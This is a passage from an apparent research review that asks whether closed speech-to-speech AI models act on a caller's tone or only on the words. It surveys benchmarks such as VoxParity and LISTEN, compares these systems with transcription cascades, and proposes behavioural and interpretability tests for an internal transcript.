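Neither set of instructions helped the crying caller much. The systems mentioned the distress more often, but ended the call in every run except one, in which Qwen3.5 Omni Plus stayed on the line under the stricter rule. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live declined to enrol the sarcastic volunteer once under each set of instructions, and the other systems never declined.

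A text model that received only the customer's words could not have told the frightened caller from the calm one, so the title of Liberman's (2026) blog post about the study, *"Voice AI" is really Text AI with a voice overlay*, goes further than the evidence.

#### Accent and age

The words often determined what accent or age the systems reported hearing. Five synthetic speakers with Indian, Australian, Nigerian, French and Mandarin accents read passages full of references to Italy, Japan or the Netherlands. When asked where each speaker sounded like they came from, GPT-Realtime-2 named the right accent in at most one of 15 runs per speaker. It said an Australian voice came from Italy and cited pronunciation details that were not in the recording. Human listeners chose the right accent in 19 of 25 judgements.

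Qwen3.5 Omni Plus recognised some accents much more often than others. It recognised the Indian accent in 13 of 15 runs and the Australian and French accents in 10 of 15 each, but it recognised the Nigerian accent only twice and never recognised the Mandarin one.

In the age test, four adult voices read lines written for a small child, about preschool, crayons and a lost toy truck. The systems were instructed to go by the voice if it conflicted with the content. GPT-Realtime-2 gave a child's age in all 40 runs and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus in 38, whereas human listeners put the speakers between 40 and 85. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live gave an adult age in 19 runs, although it had mostly gone by the words when asked about accents. How well a system recognises one property of a voice is therefore a poor guide to how well it recognises another.

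### How much does hearing the call change the action?

*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) introduced VoxParity, a much larger test with 183 scenarios from 14 sectors and 28 systems from 11 companies. In one scenario, a customer agrees to have their electricity disconnected on Friday. In one version of the call, a medical monitor beeps in the background, and utility rules then require a hold on the disconnection. The system acts by choosing a software tool, such as one that schedules the disconnection, and a program checks the choice against the correct one. A correct choice earns a credit of 1, and some acceptable alternatives earn partial credit.

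A system could score well without using the sound, since a good text model will sometimes guess the right action from the words. Mangla therefore measures how much each system gains from hearing a call instead of reading its exact transcript. This gain is then compared with that of a cascade in which Whisper transcribes the call and a text model, gpt-oss-120b, chooses the action:

gain over the null = (A − T) − (A₀ − T₀)

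Here A is the system's average credit when given the call audio, and T is its average credit when given the transcripts. A₀ and T₀ are the same quantities for the cascade. The cascade's text model receives no audio, so its score should change only when Whisper makes a mistake or leaves something out. Subtracting that change removes effects such as misheard digits.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cascade scores 0.31 from transcripts and 0.33 from audio, a change of 0.02. System X scores 0.30 from transcripts and 0.50 from audio. Its gain over the null is 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18, so hearing the calls affected its actions. System Y also scores 0.50 from audio, but it scores 0.48 from transcripts, so its gain over the null is 0.02 − 0.02 = 0. System Y does well by reasoning about the words.

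Mangla calls this the words-only null test. A system passes if its gain is reliably above zero after a correction for testing many systems at once. The main analysis covers 206 calls in which a sound should affect the action. The cue is an emotional delivery in 117 of them and something else in the rest, such as sarcasm, background noise, a second speaker or a child's voice.

#### Who passes?

Of the 28 systems, 23 accept both audio and text and so can take the test. Eleven of them pass.

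| How Mangla ran the system | Eligible | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Live, through a company's realtime API | 7 | 1 |
| Whole recording sent to an API | 11 | 9 |
| Open-weight model on a local computer | 5 | 1 |

Among the realtime systems, only Google's Gemini 2.5 native-audio Live passed, with a gain of 0.15. Neither of OpenAI's two eligible systems, GPT-Realtime-2.1 and its mini version, passed. Like the invented system Y, GPT-Realtime-2.1 scored above the cascade, but hearing the calls did not reliably improve its choices. Mangla did not run GPT-Live-1 because a separate text model handles its tool calls.

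The highest gains came from models that received the whole recording, led by Qwen3.8-Omni (0.25) and Gemini 3.7 Flash (0.23). Live operation may make it harder to act on sound, but the table can't establish this because its rows contain different models. When Mangla compared realtime and whole-recording models from the same family, the realtime model scored lower in five of seven pairs. It scored higher in the other two, both from OpenAI.

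Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was the only local model to pass, with a gain of 0.10. Qwen3-Omni-30B, two Gemma 4 models and Phi-4-Multimodal failed. Their failure does not show that open models in general do worse, because these models were small enough to run on one Mac, most of them in compressed form. Some models in the middle row, such as Voxtral Small, also have public weights.

A system can pass the test without using tone of voice. In 36 of the 206 calls, the cue is a second speaker, as when someone faintly says "mayday" behind a routine radio check. Whisper missed 35 of these voices, so a system that recognised the faint words would beat the cascade by picking up more words than Whisper did. Voxtral Small passed mainly because it used tools more often when given a call as audio than as text.

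The calls with emotional delivery are better evidence about tone. On these, the four leading systems in Mangla's results (MiMo-V2.6-Pro, Qwen3.8-Omni, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash) beat the null by 0.33 when the instructions stated the relevant rule, but showed no gain over it when the instructions left the rule out. This fits the bank results from Bartelds and colleagues, in which a rule about the caller's tone changed decisions that a general instruction to listen had not changed.

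Even the systems that pass make many mistakes. In 130 scenarios, the right action differed between versions of the same call. The best system, Gemini 3.7 Flash, got every version right in 35% of those scenarios, compared with 5% for the cascade.

The systems also missed needed protective steps more often than they took unnecessary ones. The 28 systems carried out the routine request in 41% of calls where the sound called for a protective step, and took an unnecessary protective step in 12% of ordinary calls. The cascade's rates were 58% and 15%. Some imbalance is unavoidable, because the words in the protective calls point to the wrong action. About 20 volunteers who played the same calls as a browser game made the two errors about equally often, at 18% and 21%, but they had been told that the voice mattered.

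#### Is the problem hearing or deciding?

Mangla also asked each system a multiple-choice question about what was audible in the call. All four leading systems identified the beeping medical monitor, but three scheduled the disconnection and none applied the required hold.

Mangla used such answers to estimate that the leading systems' average credit would rise by only 0.04 if they recognised every sound but otherwise acted as they do now, and by 0.28 if they always made the right decision. For the full set of systems, the estimates were 0.13 and 0.22, so weaker systems would gain more from better sound recognition than the leading ones would.

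The estimate of 0.04 is probably too low. A Gemini model screened most of the recordings and rejected those in which it could not detect the intended cue, which would tend to leave out sounds that are difficult for AI systems to recognize. On 39 cues that human listeners had confirmed, most of which the Gemini model had rejected, the leading systems scored 0.35 for recognition after correction for guessing, compared with 0.75 for the volunteers. Failure to hear cues may therefore be a larger problem in real calls than in this set.

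The kind of emotion matters too. The leading systems followed the words in 6% of calls where they had recognised panic, gasping, grief or similar alarm, but in 52% of calls where they had recognised quieter states such as confusion, resignation or slurred speech. All four sent an emergency response when a panicked caller said "There's water everywhere". All four also recognised slurred speech in an older person who said "I'm alright, dear", but continued with a routine check-in instead of arranging a welfare check. The volunteers showed a similar but smaller difference, so the right response may be less obvious in some of the quiet calls.

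The text model in the cascade reached a credit of 0.76 when Mangla gave it the exact transcript and a note on how the caller sounded. No system that listened without such a note scored above 0.57. The notes came from the instructions used to produce the recordings, so they were more accurate than any description a deployed system would have. Still, the result shows that a text model can often choose the right action when it has a written description of the relevant sound.

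VoxParity has one author, Mangla, and its recordings are almost entirely synthetic. One Gemini voice supplies 298 of the 309 scored recordings, and no human rated 247 of them. When people checked the Gemini model's judgements on 61 recordings, they agreed with only a third. But Gemini 3.7 Flash also did much better than the cascade on calls that Mangla recorded personally, so synthetic speech is less likely to explain its result. The original analysis plan covered only the pass-or-fail verdicts. Mangla chose the comparisons of hearing with deciding, and of alarm with quiet states, after looking at the data.

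### Are open models any different?

*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared two closed Gemini models with open ones on recognising emotions. Its benchmark, LISTEN, consists of multiple-choice questions about the speaker's emotion in recordings from existing collections of emotional speech. In some recordings, the words are neutral ("It's eleven o'clock") and only the voice conveys the emotion. In others, the words and the voice conflict, as in sarcasm, or there are only wordless sounds such as laughter and sighs.

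A model can score above chance just by favouring common answers. To correct for this, Chen and colleagues calculated what each model would score if it kept its habits but ignored the input:

expected accuracy = Σ pᵢ qᵢ

Here pᵢ is how often the model gives answer i, and qᵢ is how often that answer is correct. The table shows the percentage accuracy of models that received only audio, with this baseline in brackets.

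| Model | Neutral words | Conflicting words and voice | No words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 34.9 (12.8) | 36.9 (22.5) | 15.7 (9.3) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (closed) | 25.6 (10.7) | 35.8 (15.5) | 18.0 (12.0) |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 34.0 (10.9) | 38.5 (29.5) | 22.7 (11.4) |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 29.3 (11.3) | 37.4 (26.7) | 21.0 (12.6) |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 16.5 (11.5) | 36.0 (31.0) | 22.7 (11.5) |
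| Always giving the most common answer | 16.9 | 39.0 | 32.6 |

The closed models have no clear advantage over the open ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the much smaller Qwen2.5-Omni-7B perform almost the same when the words are neutral, and the open models do slightly better on sounds without words.

Chen and colleagues conclude that these models largely "transcribe" rather than "listen". The first column only partly supports this. A model that used only the words would call every neutral sentence neutral and score at most 16.9%. Four of the five models did considerably better, so they must have used the voice to some extent, though they still answered "neutral" far too often.

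The last column supports the conclusion even less, because a preference for words cannot explain why a model fails to interpret a sigh in a recording with no words. The models seem poor at recognising emotion from sound generally, at least in short clips without context. Chen and colleagues did not report how well people do on the same questions, so some of the difficulty may come from ambiguous recordings.

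When the words and the voice conflicted, the models often answered "ridicule" or "frustration", regardless of which emotion the speaker was expressing. They apparently detected the mismatch but could not identify the emotion.

When Chen and colleagues supplied a written transcript along with recordings of neutral words, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 34.9% to 41.7%, while Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's fell from 34.0% to 19.8%. Qwen, the open model, evidently followed the neutral text more once it could read it. Gemini 2.5 Flash also lost accuracy, though only by a point, so closed models do not all benefit from a transcript.

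#### Gemini against a cascade

Billa's study of Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio also included a closed model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now several generations old. The table compares Gemini's percentage accuracy on clean recordings with that of the open models and a cascade of Whisper and the text model Qwen2.5-7B.

| System | News topic | Sentiment | Commonsense | Trivia | Emotion | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
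| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.6 | 89.7 | 80.2 | 48.4 | 51.9 | 68.1 |
| Cascade | 85.0 | 88.5 | 79.3 | 38.8 | 51.8 | 60.0 |
| Ultravox | 83.3 | 85.3 | 70.5 | 37.5 | 39.8 | 57.7 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 80.5 | 82.2 | 62.8 | 8.2 | 43.6 | 52.8 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 81.5 | 82.0 | 61.1 | 14.9 | 30.2 | 61.0 |

Gemini beat the cascade on every task except news topics, although its lead was often tiny. On emotion, where hearing the voice should help most, the two were nearly equal. The eight-point lead on sarcasm might come from hearing the speaker's tone or from a text model that is better at detecting sarcastic wording. Gemini's ten-point lead on trivia suggests that it has more factual knowledge than Qwen2.5-7B. Billa could not build a cascade around Gemini's own language model, the comparison that was so informative for Ultravox. A simple alternative would be to give Gemini transcripts of the same television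 clips and measure how much of its lead on sarcasm remained.

Background noise reversed the ranking of Gemini and the cascade on sentiment. Without added babble, Gemini was two points ahead in the two voices Billa used for this test. When babble as loud as the speaker covered the words, Gemini's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 80.2%, leaving it 5.6 points behind. Gemini also lost accuracy faster than the open models did. Direct access to the audio did not make Gemini better at understanding words in noise than Whisper, a recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of varied recordings. Newer Gemini models may do better, but Billa did not test them.

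### Can closed models reason as well from speech as from text?

For several years, voice models did much worse on difficult spoken questions than text models did on written ones. The gap has since nearly closed on one widely used test, but that test depends entirely on words.

*Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) converted 2,931 questions from existing text benchmarks into speech. Of the 115 competition mathematics questions, OpenAI's GPT-realtime answered seven correctly (6.1%), while GPT-5 answered 86 of the written versions correctly (74.8%). Most of that difference probably had little to do with sound, since GPT-5 reasons at length before answering, and GPT-4o, an older text model that does not, answered only 12 correctly (10.4%).

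A cascade built around GPT-5 scored 59.1% on the same spoken problems, so a strong text model could do well on mathematics questions asked aloud if it had time to work on a transcript. GPT-realtime averaged 11.3% across mathematics, science, web research, long documents and factual questions. The open voice models scored much lower, with Ultravox at 5.9%, Qwen2-Audio at 1.4% and Moshi at 0.3%.

An earlier comparison also suggests that understanding the spoken question was only part of the problem. Artificial Analysis' *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* (2024) uses 1,000 spoken puzzles that involve logic, counting objects and following directions. GPT-4o scored 92% when both the question and the answer were written. Its realtime voice version scored 74% when the question was written but the answer spoken, and 66% when both were spoken. So 18 of the 26 points were lost even when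 the model didn't have to understand speech.

By late 2026, the best voice systems had almost reached the maximum score on this test. Journal du Net's *ElevenLabs lance Eleven Realtime, des modèles speech-to-speech plus rapides et plus précis* reported that the larger of ElevenLabs' Eleven Realtime v1 models, launched on 20 October, scored 98.8%. The next table gives scores in per cent from Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* for this test and for τ-Voice, a harder one in which the system has to complete tasks for a caller. A dash means the leaderboard lists no score.

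| System | Big Bench Audio | τ-Voice |
|---|---|---|
| StepAudio 3 Realtime | 99.7 | – |
| Qwen3.5 Omni Plus Realtime | 98.7 | – |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 98.5 | 71.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking (high) | 97.7 | 68.6 |
| GPT-Realtime-2 (high) | 96.6 | 39.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (high) | 96.6 | 37.7 |
| GPT-Live-1 (Astra, medium) | 90.1 | 74.5 |
| GPT-Realtime-2 (minimal) | 71.8 | 30.8 |
| Qwen3.5 Omni Flash Realtime | 59.0 | – |
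| PersonaPlex | 19.1 | – |
| Moshi | 4.4 | – |

GPT-Realtime-2 does much better on Big Bench Audio when it has more time to reason. It scores 96.6% at its high reasoning setting and 71.8% at its minimal one, on the same spoken questions. This supports the view that much of the earlier gap came from voice models answering quickly. PersonaPlex and Moshi, both open full-duplex models, remain far behind the leading commercial systems.

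Spoken conversation still causes problems that short puzzles do not reveal. Scale AI's *Audio MultiChallenge* uses 452 conversations recorded by people, with hesitations, interruptions and corrections, and finds that speech-to-speech systems perform worse than text ones.

High scores on spoken reasoning are also weak evidence of whether a system acts on delivery. A logic puzzle has the same answer whether the speaker sounds frightened or bored, and in τ-Voice, as Mangla notes, the correct action stays the same when accent and noise vary. Qwen3.5 Omni Plus scores 98.7% on Big Bench Audio and identified the sarcastic volunteer all 20 times Bartelds and colleagues asked it directly, but it still enrolled that caller in all five of its calls under the original instructions.

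## How could the question be tested on a closed model?

Outsiders can send a closed voice model any recording, but they see only its response. The tests so far show whether these models act on the words alone or on the voice as well, but not whether text forms inside them. To test for internal text, researchers need recordings that should produce different responses from a model with an internal transcript and a model without one. They would first have to try these tests on open models, where they can check the results against the hidden states. A developer could get a more direct answer by examining its own model, but no developer of a closed voice model appears to have published such a result.

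### What does following the words show?

Suppose a voice system approves a bank transfer whether the customer sounds frightened or calm. It may turn the speech into text and decide from the text. It may represent the meaning of the sentence without forming any text. Or it may detect the fear but have learned in training to ignore tone.

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an observation should shift the odds between two explanations, A and B:

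odds after = odds before × P(observation if A) / P(observation if B)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. In an invented example where exactly one explanation is true, a researcher initially assigns a 50% probability to the transcript, 30% to meaning without text and 20% to learned disregard. Under each explanation, the system has a 95% chance of approving the frightened customer's transfer. If it does, the likelihood ratio between any two explanations is 0.95/0.95 = 1, so the odds of transcript to meaning stay at 5 to 3. A hundred more calls of the same kind would not change the odds.

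Suppose the researcher finds a question that a model with a transcript gets wrong 60% of the time and a model without text gets wrong 20% of the time. One wrong answer has a likelihood ratio of 3 and moves the odds in favor of a transcript from 5:3 to 5:1. A right answer has a ratio of 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, and moves them from 5:3 to 5:6. A few questions like this would provide more evidence than any number of tests with frightened customers.

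*Represented but Ignored* tested four open models on recordings with the same words but different intonation or emotion. In Phi-4-Multimodal, much of the information about emotion was lost before the speech reached the language model. In DeSTA2.5-Audio, the late layers ranked questions above statements more than 80% of the time, yet the model's answers were no better with the recording than with a plain transcript. Nobody could distinguish these two kinds of failure from the answers alone.

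A system's response to tone is also weak evidence on whether latent transcription occurs. If a system blocks the transfer because the customer sounds frightened, it can't be working from the bare words, so the text-first claim is false for that call. But the model may still have transcribed every word and used the tone alongside the text. TGSLM writes each word before speaking it and still carries over the speaker's emotion. An internal text could even include the tone, since the text model in VoxParity often chose well when it had a written note on how the caller sounded.

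### Which outside tests could separate the explanations?

The table lists five candidates. The "text mode" is the same system reading written input.

| Test | Prediction with a text stage | Prediction without one | Run so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken puns whose second meaning has another spelling | Misses the second meaning about as often as the text mode | Finds it more often than the text mode | Homophones on text models; near-homophones on Whisper and Qwen2-Audio |
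| Invented words with two natural spellings | Answers match the text mode's answers for one spelling | Answers match neither spelling reliably | Real-or-invented tests on small speech models |
| Misheard names | Answers as the text mode does on reading the misheard name | Sometimes answers correctly although its own transcript is wrong | Shared errors in three open models and Gemini 2.0 Flash, against cascades |
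| A word cut off after a syllable that could begin "season" or "ceiling" | Guesses lean towards one spelling | Guesses follow how common the words are in speech | Only readouts of open models |
| Noise over one word that leaves the topic clear | Wrong answers fit a word that sounds similar | Wrong answers fit a word with a related meaning | Hidden words in VoxParity, scored on whether the system asks for a repeat |

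None of the first four seems to have been run on a closed voice model in the form needed here.

#### Homophones and invented words

The pun test relies on text models' difficulty in recovering a word from another that sounds the same. *Phun-Bench* (2026) tested this in Chinese. People were almost always right. The models did much worse, although they detected more than 90% of the puns. A voice model that converted speech to a single spelling and worked only from that should have the same difficulty. If it did much better with spoken puns than with written ones, it must still have had access to the sound. A poor result would be inconclusive, because the model might just be bad at puns.

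The closest experiment on audio models used words that sound almost alike. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) made 700 synthetic sentences in which the speaker says something unexpected, such as "white lice" where "white rice" would fit better. Whisper wrote the expected word in 153 cases and Qwen2-Audio in 251.

When context leads Qwen2-Audio to get a word wrong, the error can start in the audio encoder, before the language model. Glazer and colleagues replaced the activity of individual parts of the network with activity recorded from white noise. When they did this in the audio encoder, they recovered the word the speaker had said in 171 of the 251 cases. So if a closed model talks about rice when the speaker said lice, the error may have happened before anything like a transcript formed.

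Invented words avoid this problem to some extent, because they have no stored meaning that could bias the model's answer. The spelling of a written word determines how a model splits it into tokens. A researcher could look for pairs such as "kwib" and "quib" that lead the text mode to different answers about, say, which of two objects the word suits better. The two spellings sound the same, so one recording would cover both. If the voice mode's answers to such recordings kept matching the text mode's answers for the more natural spelling, that would be hard to explain without a text stage.

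Researchers could also compare how a model judges invented words in its voice and text modes. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found that people's judgements of invented words are shaped by a sensitivity to parts of words that text models largely lack. If a model's judgements were much closer to people's in voice mode than in text mode, it would probably be using the sound. Existing tests are simpler. For example, BabySLM, a benchmark described in *BabyLM's First Words* (2025), checks whether a speech model can tell real words from invented ones, which it could do by recognising familiar sounds.

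#### Partial and altered words

In the Llama speech model that Sternberg and colleagues examined, "white" first appears as "why". Cutting a recording of "white" short and asking a closed model to guess the word would not show whether it does the same, because a model that worked directly from sound would also find "why" at the start. The test needs a fragment that could be spelled in several ways. If a model has transcribed the first syllable of "season" as "sea", for example, it should be less likely to guess "ceiling", even though the two words begin with the same sound. Researchers should use the same recorded fragment for both words, because a vowel can reveal the consonant that follows.

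Noise tests can mainly provide evidence against transcription. Any model that starts from sound may mistake "fifteen" for "fifty", whether or not it transcribes. If a caller said "Tuesday" and the model acted as though it had heard "Sunday", the error would be harder to explain by a transcript, although an encoder that learned to translate might make the same substitution.

VoxParity contains seven calls that researchers could adapt. In one, noise covers the name of a drug, and the system should ask the caller to repeat it. Mangla scored only whether systems chose the right action, but researchers could also record which drug a system assumed when it did not ask. A similar-sounding name would be consistent with an internal transcript, while a different drug for the same condition would suggest that the model had kept only the general meaning.

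#### Shared mishearings

The test with misheard names comes closest to what Billa did with open models. Suppose a caller asks about Monterey and the model transcribes the name as "Ontario". If the model works from text, it should give the same answer that its text mode gives for "Ontario". If it answers about Monterey, it must have used information that isn't in the transcript.

*Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026) found this error in a cascade. When human speakers replaced synthetic voices, the cascade's accuracy fell by 22.7 points and an end-to-end model's fell by 9.1. The end-to-end model evidently did not make all of the recogniser's mistakes, but it may have formed a better internal transcript.

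The transcript therefore has to come from the voice model being tested. In a forum post, *Gemini Live API*, a developer reported saying "My wifi doesn't work" and getting the transcript "My wife isn't well", while Gemini responded correctly to the wifi problem. This would be good evidence against the text-first claim if Gemini wrote the transcript in the course of understanding the request, but it is not evidence about Gemini's hidden states if a separate recogniser wrote it. The developer was asking Google whether Gemini or a separate recogniser had produced the transcript.

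Asking one of OpenAI's Realtime models for its own transcript avoids this uncertainty, but that transcript may differ from anything the model formed internally when it first processed the audio.

The questions also need many possible answers, so asking for names, dates or numbers would be more informative than asking about sentiment. A sentiment question has only two options, so two systems that both get it wrong always give the same wrong answer. This is a limitation even though mishearing mattered more on sentiment than on news topics, with 66% of the sentiment errors that Ultravox shared with its cascade involving a faulty transcript.

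#### Answers that change between runs

A closed model may also give different answers to the same recording. *What does it mean for a speech-to-speech model to understand a caller?* (Brückner, 2026) reports tests of GPT-Live-1 by Parloa, a company that builds voice agents. When the testers repeated parts of the evaluation with the same inputs and settings, overall accuracy hardly changed, but the answers to about 20% of the items switched between right and wrong.

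That is a lot of disagreement, since two runs that are each 90% accurate and make unrelated errors would differ on 18% of items (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Brückner does not give the accuracy for the repeated items, so the comparison is rough. Still, a researcher who runs a shared-error test only once could mistake random variation for a difference between speech and text. It would be better to run each recording several times and measure how often the voice model agrees with itself, because its agreement with its text mode can't be expected to be much higher.

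Asking the model to repeat what it heard is a poor test of what it heard, because it can make mistakes when speaking. On codes, GPT-Live-1's spoken repetition was noticeably less accurate than its transcript, and with simpler instructions repetition was up to 40 points worse in some tests. Brückner gives the example of a model that captures a booking reference correctly but leaves out a character when saying it. Multiple-choice answers or tool calls would avoid such speaking errors.

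### How would researchers know that an outside test works?

Researchers could run the outside test on open models, whose hidden states they can read, and check whether its result predicts what is readable inside. This would also replace the invented probabilities in the earlier example with measured ones. If the test came out positive for eight of ten models with a readable transcript and two of ten without one, a positive result would have a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4. A researcher who began with even odds that a closed model has such a transcript would then, after a positive result, have odds of 4 to 1.

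Billa's study is a first step toward such a calibration, since Ultravox scored higher than Qwen2-Audio both in agreement with its cascade and in its readout. But two models are too few. With n models, two unrelated rankings match perfectly with probability 1/n!, which is 1 in 2 for two models, 1 in 24 for four and 1 in 120 for five. Real rankings would not match perfectly, so researchers would need more models. With ten, a rank correlation of about 0.65 would be statistically significant at the 5% level.

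Billa's two points are also shakier than they look, because there is doubt about whether Qwen2-Audio's cascade contained the right text model.

The models that Sternberg and colleagues trained would be a good addition. They share an architecture, but the share of current words that the logit lens recovers ranges from almost none to about half. These models continue speech and were not trained to answer questions, so the tests would have to compare the probabilities they give to different continuations. PersonaPlex could be used to test partial words because it listens continuously. In one example in *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering*, the middle layers gave "pro" while the user was saying "their", just before "pros".

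A calibration set also needs models that certainly have no text stage. GSLM never learned written words, so if a test indicated that it transcribes, the test would be wrong. Models with a weak logit lens readout are less useful here, since they may represent the words in a form that the lens misses.

Even a well-calibrated test might not work on closed models, which are larger and have had far more training in how to respond. Researchers could check how well the test generalizes by calibrating it on some model families and predicting the readout in a family they left out. They could also compare an open model with a related closed one. For example, they can read Qwen3-Omni's hidden states and send the same recordings to Qwen3.5 Omni Plus through Alibaba's API. If the open model's behavioral test results matched its readout and the two models behaved alike on every test, it would be reasonable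 to expect something similar inside the closed one.

### Can a system's text mode replace a matched backbone?

Billa could build a matched cascade for Ultravox because Ultravox's text model is public. Nobody outside Google can do the same for Gemini, whose language model may not exist separately.

Many closed systems accept text as well as speech, so researchers can give the same system an exact transcript. Mangla calls this a text twin. It is better than a matched backbone in one respect, because it includes any changes that audio training made to the language model.

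High agreement between answers to spoken and written questions doesn't show whether the model transcribes speech internally. The answers might match because the model turns the speech into text, or because both inputs lead to the same concepts. The tests in the table avoid this problem by using cases in which spelling or mishearing matters.

Low agreement between a model's answers to spoken and written questions is also ambiguous, because a model could transcribe a spoken question perfectly and still answer it differently from the written version. *Do Spoken Language Models Hear Speech as They Read Text?* (2026) reports that existing models process speech differently from text. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* examined 87 trivia questions that Qwen3-Omni answered correctly when they were written but not when they were spoken. The answer was readable in the model's middle layers for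 83% of the written questions and 62% of the spoken ones. Sometimes the model also produced the right concept from the spoken question but then garbled its answer.

Mangla's words-only null test assumes that the results of any system that doesn't use the sound will change from transcript to audio as a Whisper cascade's do. A system that handles speech less well than text for some other reason may therefore use the voice and still fail the test. Calls in which noise hides a word are a special case, because the gap left by the word can show up in the cascade's transcript too. When these calls were left out, every system that had passed still passed, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live passed as well.

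A text twin is more straightforward to use for measuring how much a system gets from delivery. *Represented but Ignored* compares three conditions: the transcript alone, the recording, and the transcript with a written description of the tone. The score is

recovery = (recording − transcript) / (transcript with description − transcript)

If a system gets 40% right from the transcript, 55% from the recording and 90% with the description, its recovery is 15/50, or 30%. Anyone could run this test on a closed system with a text mode. The test would show how much the system uses tone, but not whether it also transcribes.

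Finally, the tester has to know which model produced the answer. GPT-Live-1 can send a hard question to a backend text model, and a shared error could then come from a faulty transcript that the backend received. Testers can reduce this problem by asking simple questions and running the backend themselves, so they can exclude any answer that used it.

### What could a developer test?

Someone with access to the weights could look for the text stage directly and then interfere with it, rather than having to infer it from errors.

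**A readout with swapped recordings**, like the one made on Qwen3-Omni, would be the obvious first step. To look for a transcript, the developer should count how many of the spoken words are readable and compare them with synonyms and similar-sounding words. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* found that real audio also affected the readout in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a second model with a different design. The method also takes little compute, with only one matrix multiplication for each position read. If few words are readable, the developer should check with probes before concluding that the rest are absent.

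**Erasing word information and counting valid answers** would show whether the model needs the words. Accuracy was near zero in Billa's result, which left open whether the models had lost the content or could no longer answer at all. Suppose a developer erases word information at the audio positions and asks 1,000 questions with two options each. If the model gives 480 right answers, 470 wrong ones and 50 invalid ones, it can still respond but has lost what it needed from the speech. If all 1,000 answers are invalid, the erasure has left the model unable to answer.

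The Qwen3-Omni researchers made this kind of distinction when they removed layers one at a time. On the clip about the Kennedy assassination, they checked separately whether the event was still readable, whether the answer was still readable, and whether the model produced a valid response. Removing either of the first two layers stopped the event from forming, while removing the last layer broke only the response. These results come from a single clip, but the same three checks would make an erasure experiment much easier to interpret.

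The developer could test whether the model treats speech and writing as interchangeable by patching hidden states from one into the other. For example, the developer could copy the states for "France" from a written prompt, one layer at a time, into a recording about the capital of the United Kingdom. If the answer changed to Paris from an early layer onward, that would support the idea that the model quickly turns speech into something it handles like text. To distinguish a transcript from a concept, the developer could copy the states for "physician" into a recording that contains "doctor" and ask the model to quote the speaker. The model should say "physician" if the patched states act as a transcript, but could say either word if they represent a concept shared by both.

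The two inputs don't line up position by position, because a spoken word usually takes up several positions and a written one may take up only one. This could make the patch fail even in a model with a clear transcript. Copying states between two recordings that name different countries would show how well patching works when both inputs are speech. Modica and colleagues traced spoken and written facts separately in Spirit LM and did not copy states between them, so this experiment would be new for that model too.

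*Represented but Ignored* shows why patches in both directions are necessary. The study replaced a hidden state with one from a recording of the same words in the opposite tone. The answers moved as expected, but the patch pushed the model towards one answer in general rather than specifically restoring the correct one.

**Comparing saved versions of the model** would test explanations based on training. A developer could apply the same readout to versions trained on increasing amounts of audio. Existing versions would give only a first indication, since later ones have usually also been trained on more text.

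Comparing versions of a model from before and after safety training would help test the third explanation, that the model has learned to disregard tone. If a probe could still identify fear after this training but the fear no longer affected the model's decisions, the model would have learned to ignore it. Such versions exist for GPT-Live, since internal and external testers began testing the models before they had any safety training, according to OpenAI's system card.

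#### Has a developer published any of this?

No company seems to have published such a result for its own closed voice model. OpenAI's GPT-Live system card covers response safety but does not include a readout of the model's hidden states.

Related work shows that access is the main obstacle. Anthropic has read and altered the hidden states of its Claude models, though not with speech. *AudioSAE* (2026) mentions that researchers have applied sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states down into simpler features, to GPT-4o, but describes their use on audio models as largely unexplored. Most of the researchers who examined Qwen3-Omni work at Amazon, which has its own voice model, Nova 2 Sonic, but they studied Alibaba's model, whose weights are public.

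A company could provide the missing evidence without releasing its weights. It could run the readout on recordings chosen by outside researchers and publish the share of spoken words the readout recovered at each layer, along with the results for control words.
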